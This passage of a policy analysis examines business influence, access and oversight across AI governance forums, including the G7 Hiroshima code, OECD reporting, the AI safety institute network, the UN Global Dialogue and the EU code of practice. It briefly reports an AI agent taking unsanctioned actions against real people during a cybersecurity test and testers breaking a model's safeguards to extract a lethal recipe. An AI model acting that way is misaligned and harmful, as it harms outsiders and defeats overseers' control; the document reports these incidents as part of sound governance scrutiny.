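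A single round with twenty volunteer organisations cannot show the cultural shift that the post describes, in which transparency is becoming the norm. Organisations that dislike disclosure had no reason to take part, and showing a trend requires at least two rounds. Wan and colleagues' transparency index, which fell in 2025, does not support the claim either.

Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure, and that companies often cited European Union law as a guide to their practices. This complicates the case for the code, because some of the good conduct that companies report under it may come from a binding law.

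Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports of 9 to 60 pages each, received 110 responses to a survey, and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. Most answers in the reports were general and hard to verify, and few organisations clearly distinguished current practices from plans. Companies described programmes for testing their models but rarely gave an error rate or any other figure that would show whether the programmes worked.

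The form was partly responsible, because many questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how. But Bogen and colleagues also found that some large developers under intense public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, and pointed readers to documents on their own websites. Companies can change those pages later, which makes it hard to compare reports from year to year. The framework's stated purpose is to make companies' practices transparent and comparable, and on this evidence the first round largely failed to make them comparable.

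### Have companies changed any of the texts?

The clearest change that follows companies' requests is in the reporting framework. Participants in the first round asked for simpler forms and separate questions for developers and for companies that use other people's models. On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, which provides both. Participants also strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage participation, and the OECD has not introduced a ranking.

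This is good evidence of influence but poor evidence of capture. Bogen and colleagues, several of whom work for a non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, also recommended questions that fit an organisation's role. More structured questions could make the reports easier to compare, which would serve the public. The OECD (2026) said the change was also meant to help small and medium-sized companies take part. The public benefit of having no ranking is less clear, but the participants' argument about honesty has some merit, because a developer that admits to a failed test might well rank below one that never ran it.

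Bogen and colleagues also wanted each report to show whether anyone independent had audited its contents, who had done so and what they had found. The OECD's summary of the new version mentions simplicity, roles, new technology and a catalogue of tools, but no independent audit. The disclaimer that the OECD does not verify reports remains in place. The OECD therefore quickly made changes that make reporting easier, but did not announce an important one that would make it more demanding. This pattern would be expected if companies had more influence than their critics, but also if the OECD had limited staff and was trying to attract volunteers.

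The pledges give some idea of how well this attempt to attract volunteers has worked. The OECD announced in May that more than 50 organisations had promised to report under version 2.0. About 20 of the 55 it named had published a 2026 report by the end of November. The others may still do so, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

The evidence of business influence on the due diligence guidance is thinner. The final text lacks the list of harms that unions and campaigners wanted, and a shorter list of specific harms would suit many companies. But neither TUAC nor OECD Watch accuses business of removing anything. Governments that disagreed about which harms to name could have settled on general language without pressure from business. A researcher would need the successive drafts and Business at OECD's comments on them to choose between these explanations.

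The declaration on children that the leaders adopted at Evian raises a similar problem. Tanner and colleagues report that it favours a harmonised framework over separate national regulations. Employers like this idea, and Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) supports making rules work together across borders because it helps companies that operate in several countries. Yet nothing published shows that the lunch led to the declaration's wording. Governments have wanted common rules for their own reasons since long before the AI industry existed, and a common rule can be strict.

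The early history of the Hiroshima code is the largest gap in the evidence. A comparison of the October drafts would miss any influence that companies had over the summer. The questionnaire has the same problem, because the task force had contributed before the OECD tested its draft. Business at OECD describes the OECD as "informed by leading AI developers" when it helped to build the framework. This confirms that the companies had access at that stage, but it does not identify any question that they added, softened or removed.

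### The case for the present arrangements

G7 leaders answer to voters, unlike the regulators who wrote Basel II. If Altman persuaded the leaders to adopt a bad policy over lunch, their opponents could campaign against it. This is a strong defence of the G7 for decisions that people can see, but a much weaker one for the wording of a voluntary code, which no parliament votes on and which the leaders did not mention in their Evian texts.

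The companies' knowledge is a better reason to involve them. A government official who has never trained a large model could easily write a question that no developer can answer, or one that every developer can answer with a harmless "yes". People from Anthropic or OpenAI would spot both mistakes, but they would also know which questions might embarrass their employers, and nobody could expect them to volunteer those. Their expertise is a reason to include developers on the task force, but it does not explain why developers and other companies needed 14 of the 17 places, when university researchers and independent evaluators also understand how to test a model.

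The best defence of version 2.0 is probably that the code is voluntary, so the OECD needs a questionnaire that companies will accept. An audit or a ranking might produce excellent reports from three firms and nothing from the rest. There is some truth in this. But companies helped to design the original questionnaire, which was easy to answer, and fewer than half of the task force's members answered it. The OECD may therefore be giving up more in rigour than it gains in coverage.

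CAIDP, by contrast, sees the code's voluntary nature as a reason to legislate. In a June 2025 statement to the G7, it welcomed the Hiroshima process and praised the companies that had reported, but urged the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law because voluntary commitments do not give people clear legal protection. A bill would also give groups that missed the G7's week of consultation a second chance to comment.

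The OECD's defenders can point to its critics' complaints as evidence of access. TUAC and OECD Watch knew about the due diligence guidance years in advance, met the officials working on it, and could explain in detail what was wrong with the result. By comparison, people had a week to comment on the Hiroshima principles through a survey, and most of them probably never heard about it.

### Scores for access and oversight

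As before, *met* is the worst score.

| Forum | Condition | Score | Main reason | What would improve the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Closed access | Met | Governments negotiate in private, and the host chooses which outsiders the leaders hear | Drafts open to comment for months, with published replies, and equal invitations for public interest groups |
| G7 | Weak oversight | Partly met | Parliaments and voters can question the leaders, but no outside body reviews the code | An independent review of whether the code works, to which the governments must respond |
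| OECD | Closed access | Partly met | Unions and campaigners can comment on drafts, but companies dominated the reporting task force | A better balance on task forces, and published numbers for each type of member in expert groups |
| OECD | Weak oversight | Partly met | Member governments supervise the staff and revise the texts, but nobody checks the companies' reports | Independent checks on a sample of reports, with published results |

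The G7 would score *partly met* for access if the October 2023 survey counted as a real opportunity to comment. The survey was open to everyone, but respondents had only a week's notice, ministers had already agreed on the draft, and comments went through only one of the negotiating parties. Outsiders therefore had very little chance of changing anything.

The G7's score for oversight is generous because it rests on powers that parliaments have but seem to use rarely on this subject. Someone who thinks powers hardly matter until they are used could reasonably choose *met*. The milder score is defensible because a single awkward question in a national parliament could force a minister to explain the code.

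The difficulty at the OECD is that the same governments negotiate and supervise the work. Their supervision has some practical effect, as they revised the AI Principles in 2024. The unions and OECD Watch can publicly criticise a text and ask for changes but cannot require them.

The OECD could improve its own score fairly soon. It plans another analysis, and encouraged organisations that wanted to be included to report by 1 September 2026. Sixteen organisations have now reported twice, so its staff can check which promises from 2025 had become practice a year later. They could also compare what a developer reports about its safeguards with what independent evaluators have found. If the OECD published the cases where the two differ, a poor report would have a consequence for the first time.

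## Access and oversight in the network of AI safety institutes

Government institutes already produce some of the independent test results that the OECD could compare with developers' reports. They share methods through the institute network, the most technical of the three forums. Outsiders have little access to the network's meetings. Most of the institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and in September 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it also needed the consent of the developer's government.

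### From one Seoul meeting to another

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link such institutes in a network. According to Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, the network's purpose was to make members' technical work and approaches to safety compatible. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul text but are not among the ten current members. Germany decided to create an institute only in June 2026, as Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*.

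The members soon began testing models together. Their third joint exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Britain, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which aimed to develop shared ways of testing agents.

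During the same year, the word "safety" disappeared from three names.

| Date | Body | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

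The network's members confirmed their new name after a meeting in San Diego. The UK government said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and that public trust was vital for people to adopt the technology. The members met in Seoul again in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first best practice document.

### What the network decides

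The network's main decisions so far concern how to test a model, and it makes no rules for developers. But the choice of test method can determine whether a law applies to a model. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 hacking problems when an evaluator uses a plain prompt, and 45 after the evaluator spends a week improving the prompt. A law that restricts models that solve more than 40 would apply only if the evaluator used the improved prompt. A developer that wanted to avoid the restriction would prefer the plain one.

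The document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comes down on the demanding side of this question. It warns that evaluators may badly underestimate a model if they do not try to draw out its abilities, and asks them to record each change they make along the way. It also advises them to:

- define what they want to measure before they run a test;
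- check whether the model may have seen the questions in training;
- score every model's answers in the same way;
- compare a sample of machine-graded answers with human judgements.

This advice is sensible, and some of it would make it harder for a developer to hide a dangerous ability. But the document covers only automated tests of models, mostly ones that already exist. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. An evaluator could follow every recommendation and learn nothing about the behaviour seen in July, when a Claude agent attacked a real software project.

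Interpreting the results is also out of scope, so two evaluators who agree that a model solved 45 problems may still disagree about whether it is dangerous, which is the question regulators most need to answer.

Before the network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that members work towards agreement on safety practices, particularly safety frameworks. These are companies' policies for handling dangerous capabilities, and a common standard for them would have constrained developers much more directly than advice on benchmarks.

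The narrow scope can be explained without capture. New evaluators will probably start with automated tests because these are relatively cheap and the science of testing agents is less settled. The members plan to focus on agents next, and nothing they have published suggests that a company asked them to leave anything out.

### Who attends and who drafts

Outsiders attend some of the network's events. According to NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, representatives from industry and other technical organisations joined the members in San Diego. AISI reports that industry leaders and civil society organisations were present in Seoul. Neither account names the companies or groups, gives their numbers or records what they said. The accounts also do not show whether civil society representatives saw the guidance before the members had finished it.

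The members appear to work by consensus, but some have contributed more of the text than others. NIST says the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. The network's document states that it builds on that guide. British and Singaporean work, including software from both countries, also appears in the document, so the Americans did not write the network's views alone.

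Outsiders could have tried to influence the network indirectly by commenting on the American draft, which NIST had published for comment by February 2026. A motoring association interested in self-driving lorries, for example, would have needed to know that an American technical draft might become international guidance five months later. Even then, its comments might not have reached the network, because the network's document links to the initial public draft, which NIST wrote before receiving any comments. The members may have seen the comments anyway, but they do not say so.

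NIST also says that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Every government does this in international meetings, though few say so openly. Still, because most frontier developers in the member countries are American, it is a reason to be cautious about treating the network's advice as purely scientific.

Membership also limits access. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues observed that only high-income countries and the EU had set up AI safety institutes, and that China preferred to cooperate through the United Nations. Kenya has since joined the network, but China has not. India, which has an institute according to Wählisch, is not one of the ten members either.

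The members do share some of their thinking before they agree on guidance. A post from February 2026 listed open questions from the San Diego meeting, and several institutes later published their own answers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, France's about what to do with limited time and computing power, and Canada's about disclosure. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry ministry (ISED), argues that evaluators should provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results, except details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. The network could apply much of this advice to its own meetings, where the guest list is kept secret even though it contains no such details.

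### How the institutes get access to models

AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, and changing that would require legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. CAISI relies on agreements with developers. Axios reported in May 2026 that CAISI had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

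The European Union's AI Office is the main exception, because it also enforces the AI Act. Araujo and colleagues describe it as the only such body whose work was tied to a regulatory process at the time. Over the next few years, comparing what the AI Office and AISI learn about the same models could show whether legal powers yield better information than voluntary cooperation.

For some time, AISI could rely on the goodwill of leading developers, who let it test their models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. But in 2026 the American government began to decide which foreigners could use the most advanced American models. When it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, British officials lobbied for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports a source's view that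 there was "zero chance" of special treatment. The United States later lifted the restrictions for everyone.

### The September 2026 request

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first submitting it to AISI. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic limited the model to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model the same week.

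A fuller explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report. Anthropic seemed to have complied, while OpenAI declined to comment.

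The White House then reversed course, and American developers could again give AISI early access, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), also citing the Telegraph, attributes the change to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

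Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days, from its launch to the report of the reversal. Restoring access could not make up for a missed chance to test a model before its release. Anthropic and OpenAI had both launched further models on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), so even a short interruption could affect several important releases.

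The American request was reasonable in purpose, because a model that is very good at finding security flaws might find them in American government systems, and officials would want to fix those before more people had the model. But this supports a short delay for particular models better than a general rule based on where a company is headquartered. The request also left Britain, the network's coordinator, dependent on the goodwill of another member's government.

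### Does dependence discourage criticism?

Suppose an inspector can visit three tyre factories, but only by invitation. At one of them, a tyre bursts at an ordinary motorway speed. If the inspector publishes the result, the manufacturer may withdraw the invitation, and the inspector could no longer inspect a third of the market. Telling the manufacturer privately might get the tyre fixed and keep the factory open to inspection, but drivers would never learn about the failure.

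Wählisch sees the same problem for AI institutes. A company can also mention government testing in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought its response was good enough. It could then gain credibility from an institute's name even if the institute never softened a finding.

AISI's record is better than one would expect from this argument. On 4 August it published an account of the July incident, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the reported return of access, it published a further investigation of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, accepts that some of the model's behaviour was concerning.

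However, the incident was an unusual test of AISI's independence. The agent's targets were outsiders, so one of them might have exposed the incident if AISI had not. AISI also had to admit its own mistakes, because it had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. An unflattering result that only AISI and the developer knew about would be a harder test, and the public would not notice if AISI failed it.

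Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after the August report appeared, and the available evidence suggests that it did so because of the White House rather than to punish AISI for the report. Anthropic publicly linked the limits on the model to its talks with the US government, and an American official later defended the policy. OpenAI's decision to let AISI test Astra that week is harder to explain, but American agencies may have finished with Astra first, or the request may have come later. Even if Anthropic did not intend to punish AISI, other institutes could see how quickly they might lose access.

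Journalists have reported other findings that would embarrass a developer. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how AISI's staff broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. They also got another system to give a recipe for a lethal homemade mixture. The newspaper agreed to withhold that system's name for safety reasons. Withholding it was probably right while the weakness remained, but it also spared the developer any public pressure to fix it.

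### The case for staying close to developers

Institutes that do not regulate may learn more than a regulator would, because a company may send the engineers who built the model if it expects useful advice but will send lawyers if it expects a fine. Araujo and colleagues thought that AISI and its American counterpart had built productive relationships with developers, and that leaving regulation to other agencies would let the institutes concentrate on the science. This argument resembles the general case for expert networks, except that these experts need the companies' products as well as their knowledge.

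In the same study, written when the institutes were less than a year old, Araujo and colleagues described two worries about this closeness. Officials who relied on companies' cooperation might have poor incentives for oversight, and a friendly voluntary arrangement might make governments less willing to regulate effectively. The researchers recommended transparency as a partial remedy. They reported no case of an institute changing a finding to please a company, so the study is better evidence of a risk of capture than of capture itself.

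Their second worry, which deserves more attention than it gets, is that AISI could report honestly on every model it tested and still help developers avoid a law, if ministers pointed to its work whenever someone proposed one. Olney expected a weak railway commission to have a similar effect. The evidence so far is mixed, since campaigners have also drawn good arguments for legislation from AISI's findings.

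The defence is strongest when an institute publishes what it learns. If it tests a model privately and reports a weakness only to the developer, the public may get a safer model but no information to judge the next one. An institute with a legal right of access could still work closely with engineers, and it would have less reason to worry that a developer might withdraw access after a critical report.

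### Who oversees the institutes?

The network appears to answer only to its members' governments. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff answer to ministers, and ministers answer to Parliament. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. Either government can change its institute's priorities without consulting the other members.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a paper from April 2026, examined oversight in six arrangements for governing AI, including AISI. Rost scored each on six dimensions, using four grades: strong, adequate, strained and failing. AISI's results on two of them were far apart:

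| Dimension | What Rost asked | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Can an independent body see what happens, demand an explanation and impose consequences? | Adequate | AISI publishes reports and test software, and a parliamentary committee can question it |
| Corrigibility | Can anyone outside the company correct, limit or stop the AI system? | Failing | AISI cannot require changes to a model or block its release |

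The first grade looks generous, because Rost's test for accountability includes demonstrated enforcement and AISI has no means of enforcing anything against a developer. The grade makes more sense as a judgement of how well Parliament and the public can hold AISI itself to account. Rost acknowledges having designed the framework and assigned all the grades alone, and accepts that others might reasonably grade borderline cases differently.

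Rost also pointed out that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide a model. A few months later, in September, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. A committee of MPs that relied on official notices might not have found out.

Rost was too pessimistic in describing the network's coordinating role as increasingly nominal because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. Three months later, the members completed their guidance, which was modeled mainly on an American draft, and the United States was still a member. The White House request shows that coordination remains fragile, but the network was still producing work.

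CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the US government had not released the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it had finalised in August. Members of Congress can question officials about the framework, but outside experts cannot check whether its tests are any good until they can read it.

Outsiders can at least examine some of the tools. AISI has released Inspect, its software for running tests, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Someone with access to a model can therefore repeat some types of test and challenge a result. This helps catch mistakes, but it does not show which tests an institute decided not to run or which findings it kept private.

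### Movement between institutes and companies

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them work for developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise AISI for bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. Geoffrey Irving, for example, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist.

Such recruits give officials knowledge that would otherwise stay inside the companies. They may also keep friendships there, or hope to return for a higher salary. Haselmann and colleagues found that central bankers with long careers at large banks were more likely to echo their national champion, so the concern is reasonable. But they compared many officials' speeches, and a few well-known careers are not enough for a similar comparison in AI.

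Irving's conduct does not fit the pattern. Butcher reports that, after leaving AISI, Irving told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. But one outspoken former official is weak evidence about everyone else. The institutes do not appear to publish how many of their staff come from developers or leave to join them, or how often staff must stay away from tests of a former employer's model. Those figures would be easy to collect and much more informative than anecdotes.

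### Did companies or governments change the focus?

Replacing "safety" with narrower language might look like a success for any developers who wanted to weaken the institutes. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that the focus had always been security, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had also worked on AI's potential to manipulate public opinion and reinforce social biases. Companies that sell AI for recruitment or policing might well be glad to lose a government tester of social bias.

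The order of events fits a political explanation better. Britain and the United States refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. Britain renamed its institute that month, the Trump administration renamed the American one in June, and the network changed its name in December after a meeting that the Americans hosted. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain was aligning itself with new American priorities. None of these accounts shows a developer asking for the new names or the narrower focus.

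The article overstates the change when it says both institutes now focus only on security risks. AISI's October 2026 investigation was about alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend. A focus on security is also not clearly easier for developers, because a tester's finding that a model can help hackers may harm a company more than a finding that the model gives biased answers.

Company influence explains the events of 2026 even less well. In June the American government stopped Anthropic from serving foreign customers, and in September it interrupted tests that developers had voluntarily agreed to. A government that did whatever AI companies wanted would have had little reason to do either. The White House also seems to have reversed its September decision because of pressure from another government.

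Governments can serve an industry without taking instructions from it. The revised American mission gives more weight to innovation and competitiveness, and a government that wants its companies to win foreign customers may prefer tests that encourage people to adopt AI. Kahler and Lake's argument also implies that firms with secure influence at home have less need to lobby an international network. Letters between companies and ministries from before the three name changes could show whether firms had such influence. Without those letters, government strategy is the better explanation.

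Either way, people worried about biased AI lost a government tester and had little say in the decision. This looks more like what Stewart calls disregard than capture.

### Scores for access and oversight

As before, *met* is the worst score. The closed access score is about who can influence the network's work. The institutes' own difficulty examining models belongs mainly under outside information, where it already kept the network's score at *partly met*.

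| Condition | Score | Main reason | What would improve the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed access | Met | The network does not publish who attends or what they say, and it did not offer its own draft for public comment | Public drafts with replies to comments, lists of participants, and regular places for public interest groups |
| Weak oversight | Partly met | Legislatures can question some members, but nobody independent reviews the network's work | A regular outside review, and a duty to tell legislatures when a developer or government withholds a model |

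The access score is the more debatable of the two. Civil society groups attended the Seoul meeting, and anyone could comment on the American draft that shaped the guidance. Someone who gave these opportunities more weight could choose *partly met*. But the groups may have arrived after the guidance was complete, and commenters had no assurance that the other nine members would see their comments.

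Oversight varies too much among the members for one score to describe them all well. The AI Office works under a law that the European Parliament passed, while the American testing framework was still secret in September. *Partly met* is a fair score for the network as a whole, although an institute that hid its methods from its own legislature should be scored *met*.

The members could improve the access score by publishing a draft of their planned guidance on agents while the difficult choices are still open, such as how much internet access an agent should have during a test. After the July incident, software maintainers would have more reason than most people to read the draft, and useful evidence to offer.

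## Forums that are open on paper

If the institute network published its next draft for comment, AI developers might still send most of the comments. Mattli and Woods would expect de facto capture unless broad demand was strong, while proceduralists would expect the open procedure to improve the guidance anyway.

A United Nations dialogue, the later AI summits and the drafting of an EU code of practice all invited far more people than the G7 did. These forums differed in how much they decided, which matters as much as who attended.

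### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every UN member state could attend, as could companies, universities and civil society groups that obtained accreditation. CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* notes that nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity.

The United Nations' *FAQ* reports over 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and more than 1,000 other organisations. On the opening day, a co-chair put the number of participants at more than 4,000, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200. Some of these figures may include people who registered but did not attend.

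Far fewer people spoke. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the organisers set aside two hours on the first day for governments' statements and one hour for everyone else. Speakers from the floor had three minutes each, so the hour had room for at most 20 of them, or about 2% of the organisations present, and it also had to include a panel discussion. Governments also ran out of time, and the ministers still on the list had to wait until the next afternoon.

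The transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* records two speakers from the floor who used their three minutes to complain about who was missing. The founder of a youth organisation asked everyone aged 30 or under to stand, and counted perhaps 10 or 15 people. A representative of a group that works with cities said local governments had no part in the discussion, although they are the ones that put AI to use. A co-chair replied that the process had excluded no one and that everyone could have joined the preparatory meetings. This reply addressed the rules of access, but the youth speaker had complained about how few young people had managed to attend.

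The written submissions look much less like capture. The organisers received 1,532, and Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half came from Asia and Africa. At the Basel Committee, by contrast, large banks had sent most of the comments.

Companies did not dominate the leading roles either. The co-chairs received 366 expressions of interest in leading the four thematic discussions, according to a letter from the United Nations (2026). They paired a government minister with one outsider for each discussion. One outsider came from the company Yellow.ai, and the others came from the non-profits DiploFoundation, Lawyers Hub Africa and Partnership on AI. Partnership on AI has close ties to the industry, since several large technology companies founded it in 2016.

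### Who could afford to come

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the Dialogue, required the UN to run it within existing resources and left travel support for people from developing countries to voluntary donors. The four donors were the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. None is an AI company, so the money created no obvious obligation to the industry. The UN's account of the support does not include the number of people funded.

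One of the German foundations offered international travel and up to three nights' accommodation, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*. Demand for this kind of help far exceeds supply. Globethics' *Ethical AI Governance Fellowship*, a separate programme that brought people to Geneva in the same week, had more than 1,660 applications for 14 places, though some applicants may have cared more about the rest of the fellowship than about the UN meeting.

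Participants faced obstacles besides money. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions asked the organisers to help people from poorer countries get visas and to give speakers at least two weeks' notice of changes to their panel's format. They also thought that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in the discussions, and that participants had few chances to talk directly with governments. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue "partly open" for similar reasons.

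A frontier developer with an office in Geneva and a policy team can ignore all of these problems, but a single late visa may leave a small organisation in Botswana watching a video of the meeting instead of taking part.

### What the Dialogue decided

The Dialogue decided almost nothing, as its founders intended. It ended with a summary by the co-chairs, which no government had to negotiate or approve. The UN argues that this lets every country take part on an equal footing. Global Partners Digital points out that a text nobody negotiated also carries less political weight.

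The summary gives some idea of whose concerns were taken up. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, only governments ranked building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN lists four areas of convergence from the summary. One concerns gaps in infrastructure, skills and computing power, which was the governments' priority. Another covers human rights and the protection of children. Safety has no area of its own, although the summary says that countries should weigh AI's opportunities against its risks.

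The five coalitions had also asked that the summary adopt a precautionary approach and call for bans or moratoria on some uses of AI, such as mass biometric surveillance. Neither request appears among the four areas.

Well-informed outsiders lost here in an open forum, but their defeat is weak evidence that companies captured it. Poor countries have good reasons of their own to want computing power and training, and governments that use biometric surveillance have reasons to oppose a ban regardless of what the firms selling the technology want.

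Aneja and Gupta instead criticise the Dialogue for paying little attention to the responsibility of frontier developers and for having no power to hold them to account. The UN's scientific panel, whose report opened the meeting, did warn that concentrated AI capacity raises concerns about "possible regulatory capture", as quoted in Venturini and Meira (2026), *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*. The United States, which has jurisdiction over most of the developers, sent a White House adviser, while six heads of state or government attended.

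Some of the companies' best access that week was at a different event. Tanner and colleagues describe the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN's telecommunications agency helped to launch on 2 July. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. It first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Its stated priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people still offline, so it is not a regulator. But executives who sit on a small commission with several presidents have little need for a three-minute speaking slot.

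Work finished in a closed forum can also be brought into an open one. At the safety session recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an adviser to Japan's government recommended the OECD's AI principles and the Hiroshima code as foundations for making countries' rules compatible. Most of the countries in the room had no part in negotiating the code. The session's co-chair cited an estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. But the Hiroshima process also had supporters outside government and industry, since the five coalitions named it as something to build on.

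The Dialogue will be a better test of Mattli and Woods's prediction in 2027. Its next co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Governments will negotiate this text among themselves, taking into account the earlier summaries and outsiders' contributions. Outsiders could therefore have less access when the Dialogue starts to produce text worth influencing.

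### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits were much more exclusive at first. Britain chose the guests for the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 28 governments and the European Union signed its declaration. Leading AI companies also attended. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, more than 100 civil society organisations and trade unions signed an open letter that called the event "a missed opportunity" because it left out workers and other people directly affected by AI.

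Six months later in Seoul, leaders promised to "actively" include a wide range of groups in discussions of AI. Only ten governments and the EU signed that declaration, though a larger group of ministers signed a separate statement the next day. The leaders' promise committed them to little because it didn't specify who would get a seat or when.

The choice of guests may affect which dangers a summit takes seriously. Shortly before the Seoul meeting, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the voluntary model testing that the summits had promoted. Many evaluators had told it that current methods suited companies better than regulators or the public. Companies prioritised tests of performance and of problems that could damage their reputation over tests for harms that might matter more to society. Trade unions would have had a reason to raise this at Bletchley, but a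 few extra guests could not have changed the companies' priorities while companies controlled access to the models.

Later hosts widened participation. France welcomed over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries to the Paris summit in February 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* reports that India's summit in New Delhi a year later tried to give voices from the global South a central place, and drew governments, large technology companies and civil society groups. It concludes that the series has won political attention and resources but has struggled to turn promises into lasting, coordinated governance.

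That judgement is a little harsh on the early summits. The first safety institutes, the *International AI Safety Report* and the institute network all date from Bletchley or Seoul. The smaller meetings had more lasting results than the larger ones, as defenders of expert networks would predict. But the American government changed between Seoul and Paris, and the new one was much less interested in joint work on safety. With only four main summits and a change that large, it is impossible to tell how much the guest list affected the results.

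The summits are weak evidence of de facto capture because Bletchley was never open. They do show that opening a forum later cannot undo its early choices. A union admitted to the New Delhi summit arrived more than two years after governments had settled on voluntary testing.

### The EU code of practice

The Brussels forum is the best test of the three because it was open and its text was backed by law. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and the code of practice describes how to fulfil them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show that it complies in some other way.

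The Commission's AI Office received almost 430 submissions to an initial consultation. It then opened the drafting of the code in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. Thirteen independent experts, most of them academics, chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, took written comments on each, and finished the code in July 2025. By contrast, the G7 had allowed one week for comments on its principles and no time for comments on its code.

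Access was still unequal. Model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs during the drafting. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave providers privileged access, and that most other participants had to rely on large online meetings with little room for discussion.

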